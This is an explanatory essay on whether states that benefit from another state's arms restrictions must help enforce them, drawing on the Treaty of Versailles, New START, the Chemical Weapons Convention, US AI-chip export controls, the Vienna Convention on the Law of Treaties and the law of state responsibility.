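# Whether a state that benefits from another's arms restrictions must help enforce them

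## Who gains from an arms restriction, and what helping to enforce it can mean

An arms restriction is a limit on what a state may do with weapons or technology with military uses, including whether it may build, hold or buy them. Some states accept such limits in a treaty. Others submit to them after losing a war, or find that a foreign supplier may no longer sell to them. A limit usually benefits more states than those that drew it up, because it makes the restricted state's neighbours and rivals safer, including some that never joined the agreement. This raises the question of whether the states that benefit must help enforce it.

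After the First World War, the United States had a legal right to a disarmed Germany but no obligation to help keep it disarmed. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and opened German arms factories to foreign inspectors. American negotiators had helped to write it, but the United States never ratified it and instead made a separate treaty with Germany in August 1921. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty between the United States and Germany restoring friendly relations* (1921) gave the United States the advantages that Versailles had stipulated for it, including German disarmament, and let it choose whether to join the supervising commissions. A French official could have called this arrangement unfair while accepting that it was lawful.

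### What beneficiaries gain

Part of the gain from an arms restriction is safety, which is hard to withhold from outsiders. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the reduction in radioactive fallout also benefited states that had not joined. For this reason, Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, count non-parties among the beneficiaries of such agreements.

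Other gains go only to the states that the agreement names. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons, a party that suffers a chemical attack may receive gas masks and detection equipment from the others. Parties also trade sensitive chemicals with one another under lighter rules. The victors of 1918 divided most of the air material that Germany surrendered. According to the U.S. State Department's *Air clauses*, France and Britain each took 30 per cent of it, the United States and Italy 15 per cent each, and Japan and Belgium 5 per cent each.

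A state can dispute how much safer another's arms restrictions make it. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), Tanner's history of arms control after wars, recounts that British and American leaders in 1919 wanted Germany disarmed but also feared that too small a German army would fail to hold back the Bolshevik revolution. A state told that it must help enforce a restriction because it benefits may therefore reply that it has not gained much.

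### Three kinds of restriction, and who pays for them

Victors impose the first kind on a defeated state. Tanner describes such regimes as unilateral, coercive and often punitive, and he thinks the coercion prevents them from becoming lasting agreements. The Allies kept Germany out of the peace conference, and Article 207 of the treaty made it pay for its own inspection. The upkeep of the military, naval and air inspectors came to about 21.8 million, 3.8 million and 3.1 million gold marks respectively, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Iraq lost oil income after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United Nations banned its oil exports until it had destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. But when a restricted state resists, the effort of pressing it to comply falls on the states that want the restriction kept.

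States accept the second kind of restriction mutually. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that lapsed in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and gave each the right to inspect the other. Both gave up weapons and admitted inspectors, and both got the same benefit in return. Outside states gave up nothing. China in particular faced two capped arsenals while accepting no cap of its own. When the treaty expired, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that arms control could no longer leave China out, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

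The boundary between these two kinds is less clear than it looks. The disarmament chapter of the Treaty of Versailles opens with the aim of making possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (English text in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*). On paper, Germany was only disarming first. Describing its limits as purely punitive excludes the question of whether the other nations' failure to follow weakened the claim on anyone to enforce them.

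The third kind, a unilateral export control, is one state's rule on who may receive its goods or technology. No treaty obliges other states to apply it. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, gives the American controls on advanced semiconductor chips as its example and distinguishes them from controls that many states have agreed on. The chip controls target China, but much of the burden falls on firms elsewhere. In November 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a commentary in The Business Times, buyers there must now disclose what happens to the products, resellers need an American licence, and data centre operators must check who is using their machines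 remotely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if they file reports. Two firms in one Singapore building could therefore face different rules, as the economist Ramkishen Rajan remarked in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

These controls concern compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer does not need to own the chips, because it can rent their capacity over a network from another country. The Straits Times explained in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that until November 2026 a data centre in South-East Asia could lawfully rent out chips to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, even though American rules prohibited the sale of the same chips to China. A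 restriction that covers only chip exports will therefore miss much of the compute it is meant to control. To work, it must also cover whom data centres serve, and the firm that holds a data centre's customer list is usually subject to another state's law.

### Four positions a beneficiary can hold

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. Every other state is a third state, including one that signed but never ratified. A party to an arms treaty has at least one clear source of duties, its own promise, but the extent of that promise still has to be determined.

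Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can nevertheless grant a right to a third state, a group of third states or all states. A third state is presumed to accept the right unless it indicates otherwise, and it must respect any conditions attached when it uses the right. The United States was in roughly this position in relation to the Treaty of Versailles, except that it secured its rights through a separate treaty with Germany.

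Many more third states merely benefit from another state's arms restrictions. Israel is a good example because its gain has been estimated in money. The Arms Control Association counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention and lists Israel as the only state that has signed but not ratified it. In September 2013 Syria, Israel's hostile neighbour, agreed to give up its chemical arsenal. The Israeli cabinet then decided to stop distributing gas masks to the public from the end of February 2014. The Jerusalem Post's *Cabinet orders cessation of gas mask distribution* reports that the defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, linked the lower threat directly to Syria's disarmament. *Fears of Syria gas attack recede* (Pfeffer, 2013) cites an estimate that masks for all Israelis would have cost over a billion shekels a year, then about £176 million.

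The convention does not account for all of that money. Defence officials had first recommended the change in November 2012, ten months before the Syrian deal, and around 40 per cent of Israelis had no mask in the summer of 2013, as The Times of Israel notes in *Israel to halt gas mask distribution*. The officials' reasoning also relied on Israel's military deterrent. Still, Israel gained substantially from a treaty to which it did not belong.

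The fourth position depends on geography and commerce. A host state has restricted equipment or activity on its territory; a transit state has the goods, or only the paperwork, passing through it. Singapore is both. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, attributed 22 per cent of its worldwide revenue to Singapore, although only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest never entered the country. A host or transit state can also be a party or a third state, so this position overlaps with the other three. It needs separate treatment because how much such a state can contribute bears no fixed relation to how much it gains. A port that gains very little may be the only place where anyone can stop the shipments, while a distant state that owes its safety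 to the restriction may have nothing useful to offer.

### Five levels of help

Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, places enforcement on a spectrum from soft measures, such as technical and legal advice to a state struggling to comply, to hard ones, such as sanctions. Sorting the measures by how deeply they involve the helping state is more useful for deciding what a beneficiary might owe.

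1. The least a state can do is not assist evasion. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the convention forbids, in the wording that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.
2. A state can stop its own firms and territory from serving the evasion. The same convention was the first arms control treaty to require every party to pass criminal laws against violations by people and companies within its jurisdiction, as Dorn and Scott note.
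3. It can share information and admit inspectors. The United States gave intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, when the agency was investigating North Korea in the early 1990s.
4. It can impose costs on the violator. States that observed the oil embargo on Iraq did this, and some paid for it themselves: the UN Secretary-General argued that the neighbours and trading partners of states under sanctions needed compensation.
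5. It can use force. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 because it trusted neither Iraq's declarations nor the international inspections. Dorn and Scott regard Israel's doubts as well founded and the legality of the raid as questionable.

Even a party to a treaty can have a duty at one of these levels and none at the next. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds its members at the first two levels and obliges them to declare what they hold and open their own sites to inspection. At the fourth level, the organisation that runs the convention can only recommend sanctions, which members may ignore, and it cannot recommend military force. So whether a given state must help enforce a given restriction depends on the level. A duty not to sell a violator the missing parts, for example, does not imply a duty to join an embargo.

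For some states, the order of the levels also doesn't match their cost. Joining an embargo costs a state almost nothing if it barely trades with the embargoed country, but policing its own companies may be expensive if a large export business depends on them.

Much of the third level consists of verification, in which states use declarations, inspections and monitoring to check that a restriction is kept. It usually begins with the restricted state declaring what it has and where. Other states compare these declarations with what they can observe from outside, for example by satellite, and inspectors visit sites, some on a regular schedule and some after a specific accusation. Each method has gaps. Before 1991 the atomic energy agency did not search places that Iraq had left off its declarations, and Iraq was able to store some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium. The Versailles inspectors could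 go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, a power most governments then thought incompatible with sovereignty. Satellites and intelligence services are expensive, which is one reason verification often depends on a few rich states that choose to share what they know.

### Duty, prudence and permission

A state may help enforce an arms restriction out of legal duty, moral duty or prudence. It has a legal duty if a binding rule requires the help, so that refusing would be a breach to which others could object in law. A moral duty may rest on fairness to those who carry the burden, for example, and can hold even where the law requires nothing. A state helps out of prudence if it would lose trade, technology or goodwill by refusing.

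The three can look identical from the outside. In June 2025 Singapore let American officials carry out an on-site check at a local company that had bought advanced chips. Months earlier, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had told parliament in its *Oral reply to SQ* (2025) that the country was "not legally obliged" to enforce other states' unilateral export measures. Anyone who cited the visit as evidence of a legal duty would have to account for that statement. A state can also take on legal obligations out of prudence. Dunworth suggests that some states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly to secure trade or access to technology. Once they joined, its obligations bound them as they did every other party.

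A state can be allowed to enforce a restriction without being required to. International law lets a state respond to another's breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the violator comply. When France, in the American view, broke an aviation agreement between the two countries, the United States refused to let French aircraft land. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal found that it had been entitled to do so, though it would have broken no rule by letting them land. Similarly, the 1921 treaty with Germany said the United States was "privileged" to sit on the supervising commissions but "not bound" to.

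In arms control, even the permission to take countermeasures has uncertain limits. Dunworth points out that states may not suspend certain humanitarian obligations as a countermeasure, and that a ban on using chemical weapons might be one of them. If it is, a state could not respond to a chemical attack by setting aside its own promise never to use such weapons, though it could still stop trading with the attacker.

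## What international law asks of a state outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside the treaty unless that state agrees. The rule goes back to a Roman maxim that an agreement neither harms nor helps those who did not make it. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, bases the rule on the equality of states, since a group of states that could write rules for the rest would rank above them.

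The maxim that treaties neither harm nor benefit third states is wrong if read literally, because treaties often do both. Schweisfurth therefore distinguishes a third state's interests from its legal position. The North Atlantic Treaty damaged the Soviet Union's security interests, and in November 1951 Moscow tried to discourage Turkey from joining. The Soviet Union could protest politically, but it had no legal means of opposing the treaty. Likewise, an arms treaty that makes a neighbouring country safer serves that country's interests without changing its legal position.

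### Accepting a duty

Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intended it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Benefiting from the treaty, even for years, does not count as acceptance. Schweisfurth argues that a third state that accepts is bound by a separate, collateral agreement with the parties. Under Article 37, the parties and the third state can cancel or change the obligation only by common consent, unless they had agreed otherwise.

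The leading case arose from the Treaty of Versailles. Agreements of 1815 and 1816 had kept French and Sardinian customs posts back from the border near Geneva so the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. Article 435 of the Versailles treaty declared these customs zones out of date and left France and Switzerland to settle a new arrangement. France took this to mean the zones had lapsed, and in 1923 it moved its customs posts to the border.

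Switzerland had not signed the treaty, but its government had seen the draft of Article 435 and replied in a note of May 1919 that accepted one part and made reservations about the customs zones. In the *Free Zones* case (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it. The court found from the note that Switzerland had not accepted the end of the zones, and it told France to withdraw its customs posts by the start of 1934.

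Switzerland also gained from Article 435, which recognised the old guarantees of its neutrality. That gain did not oblige it to give up the zones, even though the same article dealt with both.

The parties to a treaty cannot oblige outside states to enforce it. In 1907 five Central American republics agreed by treaty not to recognise any government that took power by a coup. Costa Rica later relied on this treaty to resist British claims arising from the rule of Federico Tinoco, who had overthrown its elected president. The arbitrator, Chief Justice William Howard Taft of the United States, held that the treaty could not affect the rights of subjects of a government that had not signed it (Brilmayer and Tesfalidet, 2011, *Third State Obligations and the Enforcement of International Law*).

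Some Soviet lawyers wanted an exception for treaties on which world peace depends. They argued that the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bound outsiders too, because outsiders could otherwise defeat the treaties' purpose. Schweisfurth accepts the political point but rejects the legal conclusion. A treaty's importance cannot replace consent, and the exception would also bind outsiders to technical provisions that no one regards as general law. Other Soviet lawyers agreed with him.

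Negotiators have generally worked within this limit. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) set up a board that may ask a non-party for estimates, propose consultations and urge it to take remedial measures. Schweisfurth points out that the convention does not oblige a non-party to comply.

### Rights with conditions attached

A treaty can give a third state rights more easily than obligations, because Article 36 of the Vienna Convention presumes the state's assent to rights. The article's second paragraph, on the conditions attached to such rights, is the closest the Convention comes to the idea that a state that benefits from a treaty must also accept its burdens.

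The Kiel Canal shows how such conditions work. The Treaty of Versailles opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany, including nations outside the treaty. Their ships had to follow the canal's police, customs and health regulations and pay charges for its upkeep, but a state that disliked these terms could send its ships around Denmark instead.

The parties to an arms treaty could use the same device by offering every state access to inspection reports, or protective equipment after an attack, on condition that the state require licences for its own exports of certain parts. A third state that took up the offer would then have a duty at the second level of help (stopping its own firms and territory from being used for evasion), even though it had not signed a letter of acceptance.

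The device probably could not go much further. Article 36 requires a right that the parties intended to grant, and in the *Free Zones* case the court warned against lightly presuming that a favourable provision creates one. The general safety that follows from another state's disarmament is not such a right, because a state cannot exercise it, claim it from anyone or decline it. The conditions attached to a right also last only as long as the state uses it. A third state that stops taking the inspection reports may stop requiring licences for the exports. A duty that outlived the use of the right would be an ordinary obligation, which under Article 35 the state would have to accept in writing.

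Parties that worry about outsiders taking only a treaty's benefits can simply grant them no rights. The scholar Luke Lee argued that non-party states could claim some of the advantages of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because many of its articles refer to "all States". Schweisfurth replies that the parties negotiated the convention as a package and banned reservations, so they can hardly have meant outsiders to take only the attractive parts.

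### Custom, signature and defeated aggressors

A treaty rule can also bind outsiders as custom, the unwritten law formed by what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Article 38 does not prevent this. Lawyers have disagreed about how many states must recognise the rule. The International Court of Justice suggested in 1969 that broad recognition is enough if it includes the states most affected. Schweisfurth prefers a stricter test, under which custom binds only the states that have individually recognised it, because the looser test would let a majority get around Article 34. The Court's approach has prevailed, with an exception for a state that objects persistently while the rule is forming.

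Few arms restrictions are likely to become customary law. A cap of 1,550 warheads on each of two named countries is a bargain between them, not a rule that could apply to states generally. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that the only rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted. Bans on using particular weapons have become custom more often, and most lawyers regard the ban on using chemical weapons in war as an example. Such a rule forbids every state to use the weapons, but it does not settle whether a state must act against others who use them.

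A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it owes a little more than other outsiders do. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Israel has been in this position under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1993. The duty requires only restraint and would at most rule out serious sabotage of the treaty, such as supplying a party with the banned weapons.

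Article 75 leaves room for an aggressor state to acquire treaty obligations without its consent, through measures that other states take under the UN Charter. The Soviet and Polish lawyers who suggested it had Germany after 1945 in mind. Schweisfurth doubts that the treaty would be the source of the duty even then. He reasons that the same terms would have had the same force if the Soviet Union alone had occupied Germany and announced them, so their basis must have been Germany's responsibility for the war and the law of occupation. On either view, the exception helps to explain how disarmament terms could bind a defeated aggressor that never agreed to them, but it creates no duties for the neighbours who benefit.

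### Supplying what the treaty forbids the buyer

The law of treaties determines which states a treaty binds, while the law of state responsibility determines what follows when a state breaks an obligation, including for other states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts set up to codify and develop international law, completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, and their authority depends on how far they match existing customary law.

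The commission wrote in its commentary that there seems to be "no general obligation on the part of third States to cooperate in suppressing" wrongs that another state has already committed. Particular treaties can create such a duty. The commission also noted that a state that helps after the event may sometimes make the wrong its own, and that special duties arise after serious breaches of peremptory norms, the rules that no treaty can set aside.

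Under Article 16, however, a state that aids or assists another in an internationally wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice treated this article as customary law in its 2007 judgment in the *Genocide* case between Bosnia and Serbia.

Condition (b) usually frees third states from responsibility. Suppose a state has promised by treaty not to build missiles with a range above 500 kilometres. A neighbour outside the treaty sells it engines for longer-range missiles, knowing their purpose. The buyer breaks its promise when it builds the missiles. The seller could lawfully build the same missiles itself, so Article 16 does not make it responsible for the sale. The commission chose this result deliberately. If a state could be responsible for helping to break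 a treaty it never joined, the parties would in effect be binding outsiders without their consent.

The position changes when the same rule binds both states. The ban on the use of force binds all states, so when American aircraft took off from British bases to bomb Libya in 1986, Libya could charge Britain with sharing responsibility. Britain answered that the raid was lawful self-defence. In 1984 Iran accused Britain of giving Iraq aid that included chemical weapons used against Iranian troops, and Britain replied that it had neither possessed nor supplied such weapons. In both cases Britain denied helping with anything unlawful, rather than claiming that a state may help another break a rule that binds them both.

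Custom matters most for arms restrictions here. Outside states still have no duty to enforce a treaty limit that has become custom, but the limit satisfies condition (b), so supplying a violator may be unlawful.

The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the helping state must intend to facilitate the wrong. Under that reading, a government that sells for profit and is indifferent to how the buyer uses the goods might escape responsibility. The help must also contribute significantly to the wrong, although the wrong need not depend on it. The helping state is responsible only for its own part. An international court may refuse to hear the case if the main wrongdoer has not accepted its jurisdiction, because the court cannot judge the helper without judging the wrongdoer too. A complaint is more likely to end in a diplomatic protest than in a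 court ruling.

Article 16 also concerns the state's own conduct. A private company's exports are not normally acts of its government, so a government that fails to stop them has not obviously aided anyone. The best argument for a duty to police one's own territory comes from the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It also said that states have a general obligation not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts against the rights of other states.

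A host state probably has such a duty only where activity on its territory threatens a right that it must itself respect, such as another state's right not to be attacked. The duty therefore probably doesn't cover a factory that makes banned parts for a state restricted by an arms treaty. One could argue that the factory injures the treaty's parties, but their right is against the restricted state. If they held that right against every country with a factory, Article 34 would give states outside the treaty little protection.

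The basis for a duty to help is even weaker when the restriction is a unilateral export control. A foreign company that obtains controlled chips may break the exporting country's law, but the company's own government has usually broken no international obligation by receiving them. In that case, a transit state has not assisted an internationally wrongful act.

### Who may object to a breach

Under Article 48, a state that has suffered no particular injury may still demand that a wrongdoer stop. The breached obligation must either protect a collective interest and be owed to a group that includes the state, or be owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*, "towards all"). The parties to an arms treaty generally qualify. They may even count as injured states, because a breach affects every party when each one's restraint depends on the others', and the commission gave disarmament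 treaties as its example of such agreements.

A state that benefits from a treaty without being a party to it has no duty to enforce the treaty and no standing under it to demand compliance. Israel, for instance, is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it could not invoke the convention against Syria for keeping undeclared stocks, however much it gained from their destruction.

The law is unsettled on what a state with standing under Article 48 may do beyond complaining. Article 54 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) preserves its right to take "lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation, but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. Chatham House, the London research institute, notes that the articles expressly recognise a right to take countermeasures only for an injured state.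 In the *Nicaragua* case the Court rejected countermeasures by the United States on behalf of other countries, but Chatham House thinks the Court may have done so only because the United States had not met the conditions for them there.

Governments have begun to take positions on countermeasures by third states. Costa Rica holds that third states may use them when a state violates an obligation owed to all, or when the injured state asks for help. It distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, which means unfriendly acts, such as suspending diplomatic relations, that break no obligation and so need no special justification. A third state can always use retorsion. For example, it may end its aid to a violator or stop buying its goods, unless it has promised otherwise in another agreement.

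### Serious breaches of peremptory norms

States outside a treaty have the strongest duties when another state seriously breaches a peremptory norm. Article 40 of the Articles on State Responsibility defines a serious breach as a gross or systematic failure to fulfil the obligation. Under Article 41, all states must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means. They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or give aid or assistance in maintaining it.

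The duty to cooperate looks like a true duty to enforce, and it applies even to states that the breach does not affect, but the commission concedes that existing law may not yet contain it. Its commentary, in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, describes the paragraph on this duty as possible "progressive development", the commission's term for law it recommends rather than simply finds in state practice. The wording also leaves open what form the cooperation should take, so a state might argue that it had cooperated by voting for a resolution.

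The duty not to recognise an unlawful situation is better established. After Iraq declared in August 1990 that it had merged with Kuwait, the Security Council told all states not to recognise the annexation, and no state recognised it. The duty not to help maintain a situation created by a breach goes further than Article 16 because it continues after the breach is over. According to the United Nations commentary, there is no need to prove that the helping state knew of the breach, because a state could hardly fail to notice one this serious.

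Courts have nevertheless limited the duties not to recognise an unlawful situation and not to help maintain it. In 1971 the International Court of Justice told states not to recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia, but made an exception for acts such as the registration of births and marriages, because refusing to recognise these would only hurt the inhabitants. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012) it held that granting a state immunity from lawsuits over wartime atrocities does not recognise the atrocities as lawful or help maintain their results.

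The Court has set out its view of outside states' duties in three advisory opinions, which carry great weight but do not bind states as judgments do. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court concluded that no state may recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it. It added that all states should see to it, within the UN Charter and international law, that the wall stops obstructing Palestinian self-determination. It also found that parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war, had to ensure that Israel complied with humanitarian law, because they had promised in the convention to "ensure respect" for its rules.

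Two of the fifteen judges voted against the general conclusion about third states. One of them, Pieter Kooijmans, did not see why one state's breach of an obligation owed to all should necessarily create obligations for third states, and the majority did not answer him in detail.

In 2019 the International Court of Justice found that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. It concluded that all UN members must cooperate with the United Nations to complete the decolonisation of Mauritius, and left the General Assembly to decide how. This duty required states to take part, but through an organisation they had already promised to support.

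The 2024 opinion on Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is the most specific about ordinary commerce. The Court called the right to self-determination peremptory in cases of foreign occupation. It held that states must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, and must take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps maintain the illegal situation. To do this, a government has to regulate companies as well as keep its own officials away. The opinion is good evidence that outsiders can owe help at the second level without signing anything, provided the underlying norm is important enough.

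### Whether any arms restriction is peremptory

An arms restriction would create these duties only if it were a peremptory norm, and it is hard to find one that is. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of examples includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, the right to self-determination and the basic rules of humanitarian law. None of its entries limits the weapons a state may own.

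In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that neither treaty nor custom contains a comprehensive and universal ban on the use of nuclear weapons, despite their destructive power. A ban on possessing them would have even less support, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself provides for five nuclear-armed parties.

The ban on using chemical weapons has a better claim to being a peremptory norm, because it is among the basic rules of humanitarian law, though no court has settled the point. Even if it is peremptory, the norm would cover only use. A state that secretly stored nerve gas would be breaking a treaty, but it would clearly come near violating the peremptory norm only if it released the gas against people. Most violations of arms restrictions involve hidden stocks, forbidden factories or more weapons than allowed, rather than use.

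An arms violation can also be part of a larger wrong. If a state builds forbidden forces and then invades its neighbour, other states must not recognise its conquests or help it keep them. These duties come from the ban on aggression and would be the same if the state had never promised to limit its army. They also arise only after the invasion that the arms restriction was supposed to help prevent.

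### Proposals for a wider duty

Brilmayer and Tesfalidet think the law should require more of outside states than Article 16 does, which covers only concrete assistance. They propose that every state has a legal obligation not to contribute to another state's violation of international law, whatever the subject. A third state meets this obligation by staying out of the dispute or supporting the victim, and breaches it by supporting the violator, for example with military aid, biased mediation or a Security Council veto.

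Brilmayer and Tesfalidet argue that all states benefit from a generally lawful world but each would prefer that others do the work of maintaining it, so there is too little law. They do not infer from this a duty to help enforce. They imagine a small Pacific island state that must take a position on a border dispute in West Africa. It would have to collect old documents in several languages, hire historians, judge the claims and then perhaps sanction a trading partner, and do the same for every other dispute in the world. States that judged a dispute differently might sanction one another for failing to impose sanctions. Brilmayer and Tesfalidet also accept that a shared benefit does not make a rule law, because law needs the acceptance of states. For that acceptance, they rely on the rule that the violator broke and the familiar principle that an accomplice shares responsibility.

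In a footnote, Brilmayer and Tesfalidet ask whether a third state should be liable for helping a party break a treaty that the third state never signed. They are inclined to answer yes, but they see merit in the opposing view and acknowledge that Article 16(b) supports it. Their main argument does not easily support their answer, because their conclusion describes the broken rule as one that also binds the third state, and an arms treaty does not bind a state outside it.

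Brilmayer and Tesfalidet's proposal has some support in domestic law. In many legal systems, a person who knowingly induces another to break a contract can be liable without being a party to it. The comparison is imperfect, because domestic contracts operate under a general law that applies to everyone, and states have no common legislature to make one. The proposed rule would also let any two states close a market to the rest of the world by promising each other not to buy. It would be easier to defend if it covered only widely accepted arms treaties and suppliers who knew exactly what they were supplying. Even then it would be new law, and Brilmayer and Tesfalidet admit that the existing authorities fall somewhat short of their proposal.

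Monica Hakimi's 2010 article "State Bystander Responsibility" surveys the situations in which international law already requires a state to protect people from abuse by someone else. These duties include protecting people from genocide committed by or in another state and not sending refugees back to danger. They can require a state to act even if it contributed nothing to the harm, but they mostly protect individuals from grave abuse. They do not require a state to help enforce a treaty that limits tanks or missiles.

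In the *Genocide* judgment, the Court applied such a duty to Serbia, holding that it had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, although it had not committed the genocide itself. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and how much this requires depends on its capacity to influence the perpetrators, given its distance from the events and its political links to those involved. The test did not include how much the state would gain from prevention. If lawmakers ever extended bystander duties to arms restrictions on this model, the duties would fall most heavily on suppliers, allies and host states, and a distant beneficiary might owe very little.

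In a 1989 article that Brilmayer and Tesfalidet quote, Jonathan Charney warned that wider remedies for third states might "erode, rather than enhance" respect for law. The risk is clear in arms control, where evidence is often secret and a rival can present a trade war as enforcement. His warning counts against a duty to punish violators, since that would require states to act on accusations they cannot check. It does not count directly against a duty to refrain from helping violators, because Charney was writing about what third states may do.

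Binding Security Council resolutions can add duties for all UN members. Apart from those duties, current law requires the following of a third state at each level of help.

| Level of help | After an ordinary breach of an arms restriction | After a serious breach of a peremptory norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not assisting evasion | No general duty. Article 16 forbids knowing help if the same rule binds the third state. A state that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose. | It must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. |
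| 2. Stopping its own firms and territory from being used | No duty, unless it has accepted one in writing, is using a right that carries this condition, or knowingly lets its territory serve acts against other states' rights. | It must prevent trade and investment that help to maintain the situation, according to the Court's 2024 opinion on occupied territory. How far this applies elsewhere is uncertain. |
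| 3. Sharing information and admitting inspectors | No duty without written acceptance, except as a condition of a right it is using. | The duty to cooperate might include this, but its form is open and it may not yet be existing law. |
| 4. Imposing costs | No duty. It may use retorsion, but has no clear right to take countermeasures. | No specific duty to impose sanctions. States disagree about whether it may take countermeasures. |
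| 5. Using force | No duty. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. | No duty, and the same prohibition applies. |

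## German disarmament after 1919: what the signatories and neutrals had to do

The victors who signed the Treaty of Versailles gave themselves wide powers to enforce German disarmament, but they made almost no commitment to use them.

### Whom each clause bound

Most of Part V, the disarmament chapter, binds only Germany.

| Provision | What Germany had to do | What the victors had to do |
|---|---|---|
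| Preamble | Observe all the clauses, so that a general limitation of armaments could begin | Nothing in express terms, though Germany later argued that the wording implied a duty to disarm |
| Articles 159–178 | Keep at most 100,000 soldiers, abolish conscription, surrender surplus weapons and make new ones only in approved factories | Nothing. They could refuse to approve factories and limit their number |
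| Article 170 | Ban the import and export of war material | Nothing in express terms |
| Article 179 | Send no military missions abroad and stop Germans from joining or training foreign forces | Not employ Germans as military instructors |
| Articles 203–210 | Admit inspectors, give them information and labour, and pay for them | Appoint the control commissions |
| Article 213 | Assist any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations considered necessary | Nothing. The Council could decide by majority vote |

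Germany surrendered huge numbers of weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Armament, munitions and material*, part of the U.S. State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, gives totals from a German government speech of March 1935: about 6 million rifles and carbines, 130,000 machine guns and nearly 16,000 fighter and bomber aircraft. Hitler's government was arguing that Germany had kept its side of the treaty, so it had a motive to choose high figures.

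Article 203 comes closest to a duty to enforce. It required Germany to carry out every disarmament clause that had a deadline under the supervision of commissions appointed by the Principal Allied and Associated Powers (the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan). Those powers presumably had to appoint some commissions, but no article fixed how many inspectors they should send or how long the inspectors should stay, and none required a government to act on what the inspectors found. Smaller parties such as Bolivia and Guatemala had a right to German disarmament, but they had no say in the commissions and no means of their own to check that Germany was disarming.

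The import ban in Article 170 is harder to interpret. It prohibits the importation of war material into Germany without naming the states that must prevent it. A French lawyer could have argued that every party had agreed to the prohibition, so a party whose government shipped rifles to Germany would also break the treaty. The preamble supports a narrower reading, in which the ban binds only Germany, because it presents all the clauses that follow as undertakings by Germany. Article 179 also supports this reading, because it shows that the victors expressly bound themselves when they wanted to.

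In that article the victors agreed not to enrol Germans to train their forces or employ them as military instructors, although France kept its right to recruit for the Foreign Legion. This was help at the first level, which means not assisting evasion, and it covered only the victors' own armed forces. States outside the treaty could still hire Germans. The Office of the Historian's *Recruiting and military training* lists German military missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador in 1939. Part V was no longer enforced by then, but none of the four countries had ever been a party to it.

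The victors' main means of pressure lay outside Part V. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, the part of Germany west of the Rhine, and under Article 429 they were to leave in three stages over fifteen years if Germany carried out the treaty faithfully. If it did not, they could stay, but here too the treaty did not require them to.

### Britain, France and the end of inspection

When inspectors found a breach, only governments could make Germany correct it. The German army broke the disarmament clauses from the start by hiding weapons and supporting an illegal paramilitary force, according to the introduction to *The Versailles Treaty* (1919) in German History in Documents and Images.

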